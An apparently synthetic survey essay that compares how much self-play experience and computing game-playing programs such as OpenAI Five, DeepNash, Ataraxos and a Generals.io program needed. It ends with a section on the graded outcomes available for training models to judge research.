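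None of these matches used the whole of Dota 2. In June 2018 both teams had to play the same five heroes, and the rules excluded invisibility and wards, which players place to watch distant parts of the map. Until mid-August each hero had its own invulnerable courier to deliver items, which let the heroes heal constantly and keep attacking when human players would normally have to retreat. At the August tournament, each team had a single courier that opponents could kill (The Register, 2018). OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) says that the program had trained with this rule for only six days, but does not attribute the program's two defeats to the change.

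The version that beat OG could play 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and its opponents had to choose from the same 17. OpenAI also removed items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules, rather than the learned policy, controlled item purchases, ability upgrades and the courier. During training, the program varied its purchases using statistics from human games, the only human play data in the system.

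It is unclear how much more experience the full game would take. In a small test of early training, expanding the pool from 17 heroes to 80 slowed learning by only about 20%, and Berner and colleagues suggest that a program could master the larger pool with about 20% more training. That would raise Rerun's total to about 8,600 years (calculated). But when OpenAI trained with up to 25 heroes for several weeks before the match against OG, the program played the added heroes at only about the 95th percentile of players. OpenAI had not worked out why, but suggested that the network might be too small, the program might need better-matched opponents, or the new heroes might need more training time.

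## Stratego and Generals.io: hidden information with far less computing

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar each needed tens of thousands of processor cores. Since then, two university teams have trained programs that beat the best human players of long games with hidden information. One program, Ataraxos, plays the board game Stratego, and the other plays a browser game called Generals.io. Each trained through self-play for about a week on at most 16 GPUs, without learning from human games.

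### DeepNash

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a ten-by-ten board, and then they take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both pieces, and the weaker one leaves the board. A player wins by capturing the enemy flag or leaving the opponent with no legal move.

A Stratego player can arrange the pieces in more than 10³³ ways, compared with 1,326 possible private hands in Texas hold'em. The poker programs DeepStack and ReBeL gave their networks a probability for every possible private hand, which would be impossible for every Stratego arrangement. Gabriele Farina, who helped build Ataraxos, says in Zewe (2026), *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, that methods developed for poker "definitely could not scale" to Stratego.

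DeepMind (2022) also concluded that searching ahead would not scale, and its Stratego program, DeepNash, picked moves directly from its policy. According to *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), DeepNash learned from scratch over 7.21 million training steps of 768 games each, or about 5.5 billion games (calculated). That is about ten times as many as OpenAI Five played. DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the website Gravon, which put it in the site's all-time top three.

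DeepNash was probably weaker than this ranking suggests. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Ataraxos, points out that most strong players had left Gravon by then. The remaining players also didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for its weaknesses. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

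DeepNash trained on 1,024 TPU nodes. One of its developers recalls that the training took two to three months. Sokota and colleagues estimate that it would have cost between $3 million and $4.5 million at 2025 prices.

### Ataraxos

Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 to train. Its self-play took a week on 16 H100 GPUs and produced 163 million finished games and 208 billion moves, or about 1,280 moves a game (calculated). Training a separate network to predict the opponent's hidden pieces took another four days on four H100s.

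The program then played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. If the two had been equally strong, the chance of Ataraxos winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games would have been

17 / 65,536 ≈ 0.03%.

This calculation treats the games as independent, but Niemeijer could change his approach between them. That should have favoured him. He knew that Ataraxos would not adapt, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned $100 for each win on top of his fee. According to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who worked on DeepNash, considered Ataraxos's fixed strategy a large handicap. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

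Ataraxos and DeepNash have never played each other. When Sokota and colleagues proposed a match, DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

### Large steps first, small steps later

As in StarCraft, self-play in Stratego can cycle between strategies. A program might bluff by advancing weak pieces, stop when its copy learns to attack them, and resume once the copy goes back to retreating.

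Ataraxos reduces these swings with regularization, a penalty on policies that move too far from a reference policy. The penalty keeps Ataraxos from shifting too heavily toward whatever worked in the last few games. AlphaStar was trained with a similar penalty for moving away from human play. Ataraxos's reference policy instead picks a movable piece at random, then one of that piece's legal moves at random.

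A strong penalty also makes the program play too randomly, so it has to weaken during training. In training round *t*, its weight is

0.05 / *t*^0.3.

Training ran for about 42,000 rounds, by which point the penalty's weight had fallen to about 1/24 of its starting value. The learning rate fell to 1/20 of its starting value between about rounds 2,300 and 35,000 (all figures are calculated from the published settings). Ataraxos could therefore take large steps while the penalty was strong enough to prevent cycling, and took smaller ones as the penalty weakened. Weakening the penalty too slowly left the program underdeveloped. If the penalty weakened too quickly, the program improved quickly at first, but then its play became predictable and it had little capacity left to improve.

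The exact schedule may not matter much. The Generals.io developers tried three combinations of schedules, with one run each, and reached similar strength with all three.

### Training on the surprising moves

In each round, the 16 GPUs advanced 24,576 games by 202 moves each, producing about 5 million moves (calculated). Ataraxos estimated each move's advantage mainly from how the value function's rating changed over the next few positions. It trained only on the quarter of moves with the largest advantages, positive or negative, and skipped any with an advantage smaller than 0.01 in size, on a scale where a win is 1 and a loss is −1.

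For example, a move that leaves the estimate at 0.62 gives the program almost nothing to learn. A move that runs a valuable piece into a hidden bomb might lower the estimate from 0.62 to 0.20, so that move stays in the training data. Skipping the uninformative moves made each round about 2.5 times as fast. Sokota and colleagues found that skipping them also reduced the number of games Ataraxos needed and made the final program stronger, though they do not yet know why.

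They also wrote a Stratego simulator that runs entirely on GPUs, aiming for about 10 million board updates a second. To save memory, it reconstructs past positions when they are needed for training instead of storing every detail. Training games ended in a draw after 100 moves without a battle, although the match against Niemeijer allowed 200. The shorter limit worked better for training, possibly because it discouraged wasting time.

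A second network learned how to arrange the pieces before the game. The move network could learn from changes in the value estimate during play, but this one learned from the final result, which came more than a thousand moves later on average. It still learned arrangements good enough to beat Niemeijer, but it had about 326 million results to learn from (calculated), one for each player's arrangement in every game.

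### Search without listing every possibility

Ataraxos searches ahead by sampling possible arrangements of the hidden pieces instead of listing them all. The network that predicts these arrangements was trained on self-play games, where the simulator stores the identity of every piece. Before each move, Ataraxos draws plausible arrangements from this network, tries each legal move against them, and plays on for 40 moves. It does this 1,000 times, which takes about 1.26 seconds on one H100, and averages the value estimates at the end.

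The new probability of each move *a* is proportional to

[ *e*^*q*(*a*) · ρ(*a*)^α · π(*a*)^β ]^(1/(α+β)),

where *q* is the average estimate from the search, ρ is the random reference policy and π is the move network's policy. The settings α = 0.002 and β = 0.02 control how strongly the two policies hold the search back.

Take two moves that are equally likely under both policies, and suppose the search rates them at 0.10 and 0.06. The first becomes

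*e*^(0.04 / 0.022) ≈ 6.2

times as likely as the second, so Ataraxos plays it with a probability of 0.86 if there are no other moves. With β set to zero, the ratio would be *e*²⁰, or nearly 500 million, and the program would always play the first move even if the difference of 0.04 was an error (all calculated).

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo rating (published) |
|---|---|
| No search | 2,095 |
| Search used against Niemeijer | 2,218 |
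| Search with guesses that assume the opponent plays at random | 2,148 |
| Search with β set to zero | 1,733 |

Ataraxos played much worse when it searched without the β term than when it didn't search. Sokota and colleagues explain that this search exploits quirks of the move network that other opponents don't share.

The full search adds 123 rating points, enough to win about two games in three (calculated). Search added more than 2,000 points for AlphaGo Zero. The two scales are not directly comparable, because good Stratego play involves a lot of randomness, which compresses the ratings. But Ataraxos clearly gets most of its skill from training rather than search. In Barrage, a shorter version of Stratego with eight pieces a side, the policy without search beat Niemeijer 26 games to 21, with 3 draws. With search, it won a second series 31 to 14, with 5 draws.

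The same approach also produced the strongest programs yet for Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. Each Hanabi policy trained for two days on a single GPU.

### A week of Generals.io

In Generals.io, two players expand across a grid, build up armies and try to capture each other's base, called the general. Players see only their own cells and the cells next to them, plus a scoreboard showing each side's total land and units. A turn lasts half a second, and both players move at once.

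Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained their program for seven days on four H200 GPUs. It always played against its own current version, without a league like AlphaStar's or older opponents like OpenAI Five's. It received a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing, and nothing for events during the game.

The supplement to the paper makes it possible to calculate the total experience. Each of about 39,000 training rounds used 262,144 turns per GPU, so the total is

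39,000 × 4 × 262,144 ≈ 41 billion turns.

At about 730 turns a game, that is 56 million games, or about 650 simulated years (all calculated). The true number of games is probably higher, because early games were shorter. A program that plays at random almost never finds a distant enemy general, so Straka and colleagues began with the two generals only 2 to 6 cells apart and increased the distance in stages, up to 17 to 28 cells. Starting them close together meant that the result came much sooner after the program's early decisions, though it gave the program no information about strategy.

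Over two months on the game's public ladder, the program finished first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games. It ran on a laptop without a GPU and did not search ahead.

| Opponents | Wins and losses (published) | Win rate (published) |
|---|---|---|
| Human players rated 100 or above | 110–48 | 69.6% |
| Mithraaaa | 189–67 | 73.8% |
| shimatetsu | 32–18 | 64.0% |
| Human.exe, a hand-written program | 13–0 | 100% |

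The Generals.io community regards Mithraaaa as the best player of all time. The program's 189–67 record against Mithraaaa, which includes a few games after the two months, corresponds to a lead of about 180 Elo points (calculated). These were ordinary ladder games rather than an arranged match, but 256 games gave Mithraaaa plenty of chances to find a weakness. The evidence from shimatetsu's games is weaker, since a program only as strong as shimatetsu would do at least as well about 3% of the time.

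The program had no separate network for guessing hidden information, but its policy seems to have learned to do so. Straka and colleagues found that one part of the network tended to focus its attention near the enemy general. After the two sides had met but before the program had seen the general, this attention peaked on the correct three-by-three block of cells on 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. They did not test whether the policy relies on this attention pattern.

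Both programs succeeded without a league, which fits a broader comparison in MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* (2026). In five smaller games with hidden information, general-purpose methods that adjust a policy directly beat methods designed specifically for game theory. Some of the researchers who made that comparison also built Ataraxos, so the Generals.io result is more independent support. These results don't show that AlphaStar could have succeeded without its league, because StarCraft has many more possible actions and strategies.

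### Are rewards during the game necessary?

OpenAI Five earned points for gold, kills and destroyed buildings. To test whether such rewards would help in Generals.io, Straka and colleagues trained eight smaller programs on smaller maps, four with rewards during the game and four without. The extra rewards depended on the score

Φ = 0.3 · clip(log(*a*/*a*′) / log 1.6) + 0.3 · clip(log(*l*/*l*′) / log 1.3),

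where *a* and *l* are the player's army and land, *a*′ and *l*′ are the opponent's, and "clip" keeps each fraction between −1 and 1. On each turn, the program received the change in Φ. If it went from an equal army to one 20% larger, it gained about 0.12, and it lost the same amount if the lead disappeared (calculated).

Because Φ counts as zero at the end of the game, these gains and losses add up to an amount that depends only on the starting position. A program therefore can't increase its total reward by collecting units without winning, whereas OpenAI Five's point system didn't rule this out.

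The extra rewards helped, but their advantage shrank with more training. After 24 hours, the programs that received them led by about 150 Elo points on average and won 75% of their games against the programs trained without them. After 48 hours, the lead was 93 points and the win rate was 65%. By then, two of the four pairs were level, while the other two still had gaps of 152 and 219 points.

The full program trained on about 16 times as many turns as these 48-hour runs (calculated), and Straka and colleagues expect the extra rewards' advantage to keep shrinking with more training. They did not run the full program with those rewards, so it might still have learned faster with them. Their work does show that a program can reach superhuman play from wins and losses alone, even when each result comes after 730 turns.

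### Savings in experience and savings in computing

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos | Generals.io program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 5.5 billion | 163 million | 56 million (calculated) |
| Examples used for training | 5–10 trillion | about 50 billion | about 20 billion (calculated) |
| Hardware for self-play training | 1,024 TPU nodes for 2–3 months | 16 H100s for 7 days | 4 H200s for 7 days |
| Cost at 2025 prices | $3–4.5 million | under $8,000, including the guessing network | not published |

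Ataraxos had 1/500 of DeepNash's computing cost and used 1/30 of its games and 1/100 of its training examples, by Sokota and colleagues' rounded figures. Playing fewer games reduced the cost by a factor of about 34, and the remaining factor of 11 to 17 comes from a lower cost per game. Ataraxos trained on about 300 examples per game, compared with 900 to 1,800 for DeepNash, and each example also cost less to process (all calculated). The lower cost per example is partly due to newer chips rather than better methods.

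Skipping unsurprising moves in training clearly saves computing, but the evidence that it also reduces the amount of play needed is mixed. Straka and colleagues tested it in Generals.io with five runs per setting. After 24 hours, programs that trained on only some of their moves were 150 to 250 Elo points ahead of those that trained on all of them. Per turn played, however, the programs learned about equally fast. Keeping only a quarter of the moves cut the time per round from about 20 seconds to 9, and the program used the time saved to play more games.

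Another method gets a stronger program from the same games with almost no extra computing. Both teams' final programs use a running average of the network's parameters over recent rounds instead of the latest values. In Generals.io, the averaged network was about 65 points stronger on average after the first few thousand rounds, and still 32 points stronger at the end.

Fast simulators generate experience with much less computing, but they don't reduce the amount of experience needed. On one H200, the Generals.io simulator can run 42.8 million turns a second when the moves are random. Training averaged about 17,000 turns a second per GPU (calculated), so nearly all the time went into running and training the network. For OpenAI Five, running Dota 2 accounted for about 30% of the cost.

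The computing can be roughly compared with OpenAI's using a common rule of thumb, that training takes six operations per parameter for each part of the board the network reads. By that rule, adjusting Ataraxos's move network took about 5 petaflop/s-days and adjusting the Generals.io network about 1.5 (both calculated). Rerun, OpenAI's retrained Dota 2 program, took 150 petaflop/s-days. Dota 2 is a much more complicated game, so the difference doesn't measure how much the methods have improved.

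The amount of experience has fallen much less than the amount of computing. Ataraxos played more games than AlphaZero did in its longer Go run, and the Generals.io program played about as many as one of the final AlphaStar agents is estimated to have played. A person who played five games a day for 50 years would need about 1,800 such lifetimes to match Ataraxos's 163 million games (calculated).

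Sokota and colleagues recommend their approach for problems that a fast, accurate simulator can reproduce. Their 16 GPUs finished about 270 games a second (calculated). Playing as many games as the GPUs did would have taken about 470,000 years (calculated) at the pace of the Niemeijer series, which was 20 games in three weeks.

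## What made the experience needed rise or fall across these games

Many of these totals would make sense if a program needs more practice when the game hides information and when the result comes many decisions later. AlphaGo Zero made 4.4 billion moves in its 40-day run at Go, which hides nothing and lasts about 150 moves. Rerun, OpenAI's retrained Dota 2 program, played 1.7 trillion timesteps of a game that hides much of the map and lasts about 20,000 timesteps (both totals calculated).

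In the table, (e) marks an estimate calculated from published figures, and the other figures are published. A dash means the column does not apply, and PFd stands for petaflop/s-days. The computing figure for AlphaGo Zero is a lower limit from Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*. The figure for AlphaStar is one twelfth of a total that the LessWrong user alexlyzhov (2021) calculated in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*.

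| System | Year | Hidden | Decisions per game | Games | Timesteps | Simulated years | Computing | Human games in training | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon | early 1990s | nothing | 50–60 | 1.5 million | 83 million (e) | – | unknown | none | about equal to the best human |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 2017 | nothing | 150 | 29 million | 4.4 billion (e) | – | over 1,150 PFd | none | far above professionals |
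| AlphaZero, Go | 2018 | nothing | 150 | 140 million | 21 billion (e) | – | 178 TPU-years (e) | none | above the three-day AlphaGo Zero |
| KataGo | 2019 | nothing | 230 (e) | 4.2 million | 970 million (e) | – | 1.4 GPU-years | none | above ELF OpenGo |
| Cepheus | 2015 | two cards | a few (e) | unknown | unknown | – | 900 core-years | none | game essentially solved |
| DeepStack | 2017 | two cards | a few (e) | – (11 million solved situations) | – | – | 175 core-years and half a GPU-year | none | beat professionals |
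| Libratus | 2017 | two cards | a few (e) | unknown | unknown | – | 6 million core hours | none for the blueprint | beat four top professionals |
| Pluribus | 2019 | two cards per opponent | a few (e) | unknown | unknown | – | 12,400 core hours | none | beat top professionals |
| ReBeL | 2020 | two cards | a few (e) | unknown | 4.5 billion examples, with repeats (e) | – | unknown | none | beat a leading specialist |
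| AlphaStar, one October agent | 2019 | unseen map | 1,600 (e) | 59 million (e) | 95 billion (e) | 1,100 (e) | 195 PFd (e) | 971,000 | Grandmaster |
| OpenAI Five | 2019 | unseen map | 20,000 | 526 million (e) | 10.7 trillion (e) | 45,000 | 770 PFd | item statistics only | beat the world champions |
| Rerun | 2019 | unseen map | 20,000 | 84 million (e) | 1.7 trillion (e) | 7,200 (e) | 150 PFd | item statistics only | beat OpenAI Five in over 98% of games |
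| DeepNash | 2022 | 40 pieces | 900–1,800 (e) | 5.5 billion | 5–10 trillion | – | 1,024 TPU nodes for 2–3 months | none | lost to most leading players |
| Ataraxos | 2025 | 40 pieces | 1,280 (e) | 163 million | 208 billion | – | 16 H100s for 7 days | none | beat the most successful human player |
| Generals.io program | 2026 | unseen cells | 730 (e) | 56 million (e) | 41 billion (e) | 650 (e) | 4 H200s for 7 days | none | first on the public ladder |

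Measured in timesteps, the experience used rose from Go to Dota 2, with Rerun making about 80 times as many decisions as AlphaZero did in its longer Go run. But Rerun played fewer games, and AlphaZero's searches examined about 17 trillion positions, ten times as many as Rerun encountered (all figures are calculated).

The number of training games had little relation to the length of each game. KataGo, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero, Rerun, Ataraxos and the Generals.io program all learned without imitating human games, and each played between 4 million and 163 million games. Rerun's games were by far the longest, but its total falls in the middle of that group. Total timesteps rose mostly because each game contained more of them.

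Pluribus clearly shows that a program can learn a game with hidden information using little computation. Its blueprint took 12,400 core hours and cost about $144. At an assumed 100 billion operations a second per core, that is 4.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. AlphaGo Zero used at least 22,000 times as many to learn Go, which has no hidden information (calculated). However, a poker hand ends after a few decisions, so Pluribus is weak evidence about games with long horizons. Ataraxos learned a game with both hidden information and a long horizon, and its training still cost less than $8,000.

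### Outside estimates of computing

The size of a training run also reflects what a company was willing to spend. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the computing behind AI systems, estimates that training OpenAI Five took 6.7 × 10²² operations, which converts to 775 petaflop/s-days. That is close to OpenAI's own figure of 770, which covers only the GPUs that adjusted the network.

For AlphaStar's whole league, alexlyzhov multiplies 12 agents by 44 days, 32 TPUs and a peak speed of 420 trillion operations a second, and assumes that the chips reached 33% of that speed:

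12 × 44 × 86,400 × 32 × 420 × 10¹² × 0.33 ≈ 2.0 × 10²³ operations.

He notes that AlphaGo Zero used about the same. OpenAI Five would reach about 1.3 × 10²³ if the GPUs that chose its actions did as much work as those that adjusted its network (calculated). By these estimates, the three projects used similar amounts of computing, although a game of Dota 2 has over a hundred times as many decisions as a game of Go. Similar company budgets seem a more likely explanation than the three games happening to need the same amount.

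Rahman and colleagues list AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as the first models above 10²³ operations, and no later game-playing model in their dataset exceeds that level. This appears to contradict the AlphaStar estimate. The discrepancy may come from what counts as one model, since a single AlphaStar agent used only 1.7 × 10²² operations (calculated).

Epoch AI's figure for AlphaZero, 1.1 × 10²⁰ operations, is probably too low for the whole run. Even if it covers only the nine hours of chess, each of the 5,000 TPUs that played the games would have averaged about 0.7 trillion operations a second, while alexlyzhov's assumptions give AlphaStar's newer TPUs about 140 trillion. The figure would make more sense for the 64 TPUs that trained the network, at 53 trillion each (all calculated). A direct comparison with the AlphaStar estimate would suggest that StarCraft took almost 2,000 times as much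 computing as AlphaZero's games, but most of that gap would come from leaving out the chips that played those games.

### Two programs for the same game

OpenAI Five and Rerun learned the same game by the same method, so neither the game nor the method explains why they needed different amounts of experience. OpenAI Five used 45,000 years of play, while Rerun became better than the version of OpenAI Five that beat the champions after about 7,000 years. This sixfold difference came from what the developers knew when training began.

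The team doubled the width of OpenAI Five's main layer only at iteration 91,471, about 42% of the way to its match with the champions (calculated). OpenAI Five also did much of its training without information and actions that Rerun had from the start. Berner and colleagues changed only four settings during Rerun: the size of the training steps, the reward for trying varied actions, the sharing of points between heroes and the horizon. They had learned from OpenAI Five that many of their other adjustments were unnecessary.

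DeepNash and Ataraxos differ more. Ataraxos played about 1/34 as many games of Stratego as DeepNash and became much stronger. Pim Niemeijer, who lost heavily to Ataraxos, had beaten DeepNash at the 2023 world championship. This difference in strength isn't visible in their results against older Stratego programs, since DeepNash won over 97% of its games against them and Ataraxos won 97 to 99 of 100 games against each of the five it played.

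Part of the saving probably comes from how the two programs avoided cycling between strategies. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* explains DeepNash's method with matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other if they differ. Both should play heads half the time. Training adds a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which starts at 99.9% heads for both players. Their play settles at 89.6% and 26.3% heads, and those policies become the references for the next round. The next two rounds settle at about 47% and 39%, then 48% and 50% (calculated).

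Each round brings the players closer to the right answer, but it has to continue until their policies settle. In Stratego, DeepNash spent 10,000 training steps on each early round and 100,000 on each later one. At 768 games a step, each later round took about 77 million games, nearly half of Ataraxos's entire training (calculated). Ataraxos instead kept one reference policy throughout and gradually weakened the penalty.

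The programs also graded moves differently. DeepNash traced the final result back through the whole game, while Ataraxos relied mainly on changes in its value estimate over the next few positions. Sokota and colleagues removed parts of Ataraxos one at a time and found that the weakening penalty, the shrinking training steps and the choice of surprising moves all mattered. They did not readjust the other settings after each removal, so the tests may exaggerate each part's contribution. No one has measured how much of the 34-fold saving came from each of these differences.

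DeepNash treated each move as two actions, choosing a piece and then a destination. If Sokota and colleagues counted each action as a training example, the hundredfold saving in examples is closer to a fiftyfold saving in moves (calculated).

Libratus and Pluribus are less directly comparable, because Libratus played against one opponent and Pluribus against five. With six players, an equilibrium strategy no longer protects a program from losing on average, so the two programs' matches against professionals tested different kinds of skill. Pluribus's blueprint used 1/480 as many core hours as Libratus's, even though adding players makes the game larger, partly because the blueprint was much coarser. The comparison shows that playing poker well came to require much less computation, but it can't show how much the learning method improved.

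Differences within a game are therefore as large as many of the differences between games. Someone who compared only one program per game could easily attribute an early method's inefficiency to the difficulty of the game.

### Hidden information

The cleanest test would be to train the same program on one game with and without the hidden information, but none of these teams appears to have published one. The closest evidence comes from AlphaStar. During training, its value function was given the opponent's hidden units, but its policy was not. Berner and colleagues report that this improved AlphaStar's training and suggest trying it in Dota 2. Hidden information therefore seems to make learning harder, at least for the value function.

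It may also require more varied opponents, which accounted for three quarters of the play in AlphaStar's league (calculated). This extra play is not always necessary, since Ataraxos and the Generals.io program did not need a league.

The number of hidden possibilities in a game doesn't reliably predict how much experience a program needs. Stratego has about 10³⁰ times as many hidden arrangements as Texas hold'em has hands (calculated), yet Ataraxos's training games were similar enough to one another that it could learn from 163 million games. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* gives a much larger count for Stratego, 10⁶⁶ arrangements per player, but that figure matches the count for both players combined.

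Hidden information affects search more directly. In Go, a program can analyse a position without considering how the players reached it. Zhang and colleagues point out that in games with hidden information, a player may be unable to tell several positions apart, so a program cannot simply solve one part of the game separately.

### How experience should grow with the horizon

A rough calculation shows why long games look so forbidding. Suppose a program tries two options equally often at one decision, wins about half its games, and learns only from the final results. If the better option raises its chance of winning by δ, the difference reaches twice its standard error after

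*N* = 4 / δ² games.

If a game has *H* decisions and each changes the chance of winning by 1/*H*, the program needs 4*H*² games, and each game tests all the decisions at once. That comes to 90,000 games for Go's 150 moves and 1.6 billion for Dota 2's 20,000 timesteps, almost 18,000 times as many (calculated).

Rerun actually played 20 times as many games as KataGo, but fewer than AlphaZero (calculated). The formula is wrong mainly because it counts each timestep as a separate decision. A hero who walks across the map for ten seconds acts on 75 timesteps but makes only one important choice. If there is one such choice every ten seconds, a 45-minute game has 270 of them, and the formula predicts only about three times as many games as for Go (calculated).

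The value function also provides feedback sooner. OpenAI's method scored an action by how the value function's estimate changed afterwards, with each later timestep counting for about 5% less than the one before. Most of the weight therefore fell on the first 20 or so timesteps, which is less than three seconds (calculated). The program still had to learn which positions lead to victory, but it could learn this from every visit to a similar position.

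Even the horizon used in training could be much shorter than the game. Rerun's horizon never exceeded six minutes, while OpenAI Five's eventually reached 14 minutes. The team had planned to lengthen Rerun's horizon further, but Rerun matched OpenAI Five before they did.

Worst-case guarantees are even less useful for predicting real training runs. Zhang and colleagues give one for counterfactual regret minimization, the method behind most of the poker programs. A player's average regret for the whole game is no larger than the sum of the positive regrets at all of that player's decision points. Suppose there are *n* decision points and the regret at each one falls as *c*/√*T* after *T* rounds. To guarantee a total below ε, the program needs

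*T* = (*nc* / ε)² rounds.

The number of decision points grows exponentially with the length of a game, and so does the number of rounds needed to guarantee a given level of play. For limit hold'em, assuming *c* is one big blind, the formula guarantees Cepheus's level only after on the order of 10³² rounds (calculated). Cepheus took 1,579. The formula adds up the worst possible regret in every situation, including those that good players almost never reach.

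A long horizon can make the experience needed grow exponentially when a program has to explore. Suppose it must choose the right action from *A* options at each of *k* steps. If it plays at random and gets no partial credit, it needs *A*ᵏ attempts on average. With four options and ten steps, that is about a million. If it got credit after each correct action and could continue from there, it would need about 40 (calculated).

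OpenAI met this problem with Roshan, a powerful creature that waits in one part of the Dota 2 map. Early programs always lost to Roshan, and by the time they were strong enough to win, they would have learned to stay away. The team gave Roshan a random amount of health in each training game so that weak programs sometimes won. The Generals.io developers similarly began training with the two bases close together. These changes made the first success easier to reach without shortening the real game.

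### The number of actions, and the ones not taken

Chess offers about 35 legal moves in a typical position and Go about 250. In OpenAI Five's match against the champions, each hero could choose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions on average. The network chose each action in four parts, so it did not have to learn about every action separately. The parts were the type of action (up to 30 options), a delay (up to 4), a target unit (up to 189) and a place (up to 81). These make 1.8 million combinations but only 304 options in total (calculated). Hand-written filters also removed many impossible actions, leaving about eight action types to choose from at a time.

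Rare actions caused more trouble than the number of actions. OpenAI gave teleportation its own output for choosing a target, because the many ordinary spells would otherwise have drowned out what the program learned from the occasional teleport. Berner and colleagues also found that a program could soon stop using a new action, before discovering the few situations where it helped. These examples show how a large action space can slow learning, but they don't measure the effect. Increasing the number of heroes from 17 to 80 slowed early training by only about 20%, and it changed much else besides the number of actions.

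Poker programs also evaluate the actions they did not take. Zhang and colleagues describe two sampling methods that could measure how much this helps. One follows a single path through each hand, while the other tries all of one player's actions against a random sample of cards and opponents' actions. Running both on the same game until they reached the same strength would show how many hands the extra evaluations save. Evaluating untaken actions probably explains much of why poker programs need little training, but it cannot explain the gap between Libratus and Pluribus, since both did it.

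### Search, human games and extra rewards

Neither Ataraxos nor DeepNash used search in training, so search does not explain why Ataraxos needed less experience than DeepNash. In Go, KataGo gained from mixing quick and deep searches. That result shows how best to use search, but it doesn't measure how much experience training would need without it.

The strongest evidence that human games help comes from AlphaStar's smaller runs, where human data added more than 1,200 rating points with the game and the number of timesteps fixed. Go offers weaker evidence. Epoch AI estimates that training AlphaGo Lee, which used human games, took 1.9 × 10²¹ operations, less than a fiftieth of AlphaGo Zero's total (calculated). But AlphaGo Zero also used a different method and became far stronger, so human games can't account for the whole difference. Human games were not essential in Dota 2, Stratego or Generals.io.

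Rewards during the game have a similar effect, at least early on. Their advantage in Generals.io shrank with more training, and if that trend continues, such rewards mostly help a program learn sooner what it would have learned anyway. In OpenAI's one-hero Dota 2 test, though, the program trained without these rewards also stopped improving sooner.

### Newer methods and newer hardware

Hardware can make each game cheaper to play but can't reduce the number of games a program needs. KataGo mainly reduced the computing needed, while Ataraxos reduced both the computing and the number of games.

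The date a system was trained explains little by itself about how much experience it needed. OpenAI started Rerun about a month after OpenAI Five's final match, using the same kind of system, yet Rerun took one-sixth as much play. Comparing OpenAI Five with TD-Gammon also shows that computing can grow far more than experience. Epoch AI estimates that the 1992 version of TD-Gammon used 1.8 × 10¹³ operations. OpenAI Five used 3.7 billion times as many, but played only about 350 times as many games as a later TD-Gammon that trained on 1.5 million (both ratios are calculated). Most of the extra computing went into longer games and larger networks.

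## Models trained to judge research, and the graded outcomes they learn from

Unlike a game, research has no rules for scoring every attempt, so anyone who trains a model to judge ideas has to take grades from records that scientists already keep. Researchers have tried citation counts, journal prestige, scores on standard tests and other researchers' opinions. Citation counts are by far the most plentiful, covering millions of papers, while collections of completed experiments contain a few thousand.

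### The supply of graded outcomes

| Grade | Outcomes in the collections described below | Time until the grade arrives (estimated) | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation count | 2.3 million papers | years | how often later papers cite the work |
| Tier of journal | 23,000 to 40,000 papers (calculated) | months to years | what editors and reviewers accepted |
| Published test score | 19,000 pairs of ideas (calculated) | months | which method did better on a standard test |
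| Completed experiment | 4,500 (calculated) | hours to days | how much one change altered one score |
| Researcher's preference | 92 and 175 comparisons in two studies | minutes | what a researcher would choose |

The citation counts are for papers on arXiv, an online archive used mostly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists. Tong and colleagues found counts for 2.3 million of arXiv's 2.9 million papers. Early counts can be a misleading guide to which paper will be cited more in the long run. Suppose one paper gets 20 citations a year for two years and then 2 a year, while another gets 10 every year. The first leads 40 to 20 after two years but trails 56 to 100 after ten.

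Peer review gives a grade sooner, but the grade is noisy. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, cite an analysis of 48 studies in which agreement between reviewers had a kappa of 0.17. Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. If reviewers choose between two equally common verdicts, a kappa of 0.17 means they agree 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance (calculated). Gong and colleagues argue that a field's journals, which combine thousands of these judgments, sort papers much more consistently than any single reviewer.

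Completed experiments provide more objective grades, but their results also vary. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) repeated 24 machine-learning experiments nine times each to measure how much the scores varied by chance. Replications of published studies would be valuable grades because they test whether a finding was real, which citations and reviews do not. None of the models described below learned from replications.

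Counting pairs can also overstate the amount of feedback. Ten ideas ranked on one leaderboard make 45 pairs, but the ranking contains only log₂(10!) ≈ 21.8 bits of information (calculated). *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* used 10,619 training pairs built from at most 2,893 ideas, so each idea appeared in at least seven pairs on average (calculated).

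### A career's worth of feedback

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) recruited 25 researchers as an expert baseline for *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They had published an average of 18.6 papers each, ranging from 2 to 90. If each paper represents one finished project, the average expert had seen the outcomes of about 19 project choices, plus any failures that never became papers. The earlier estimate for a thirty-year career was 120.

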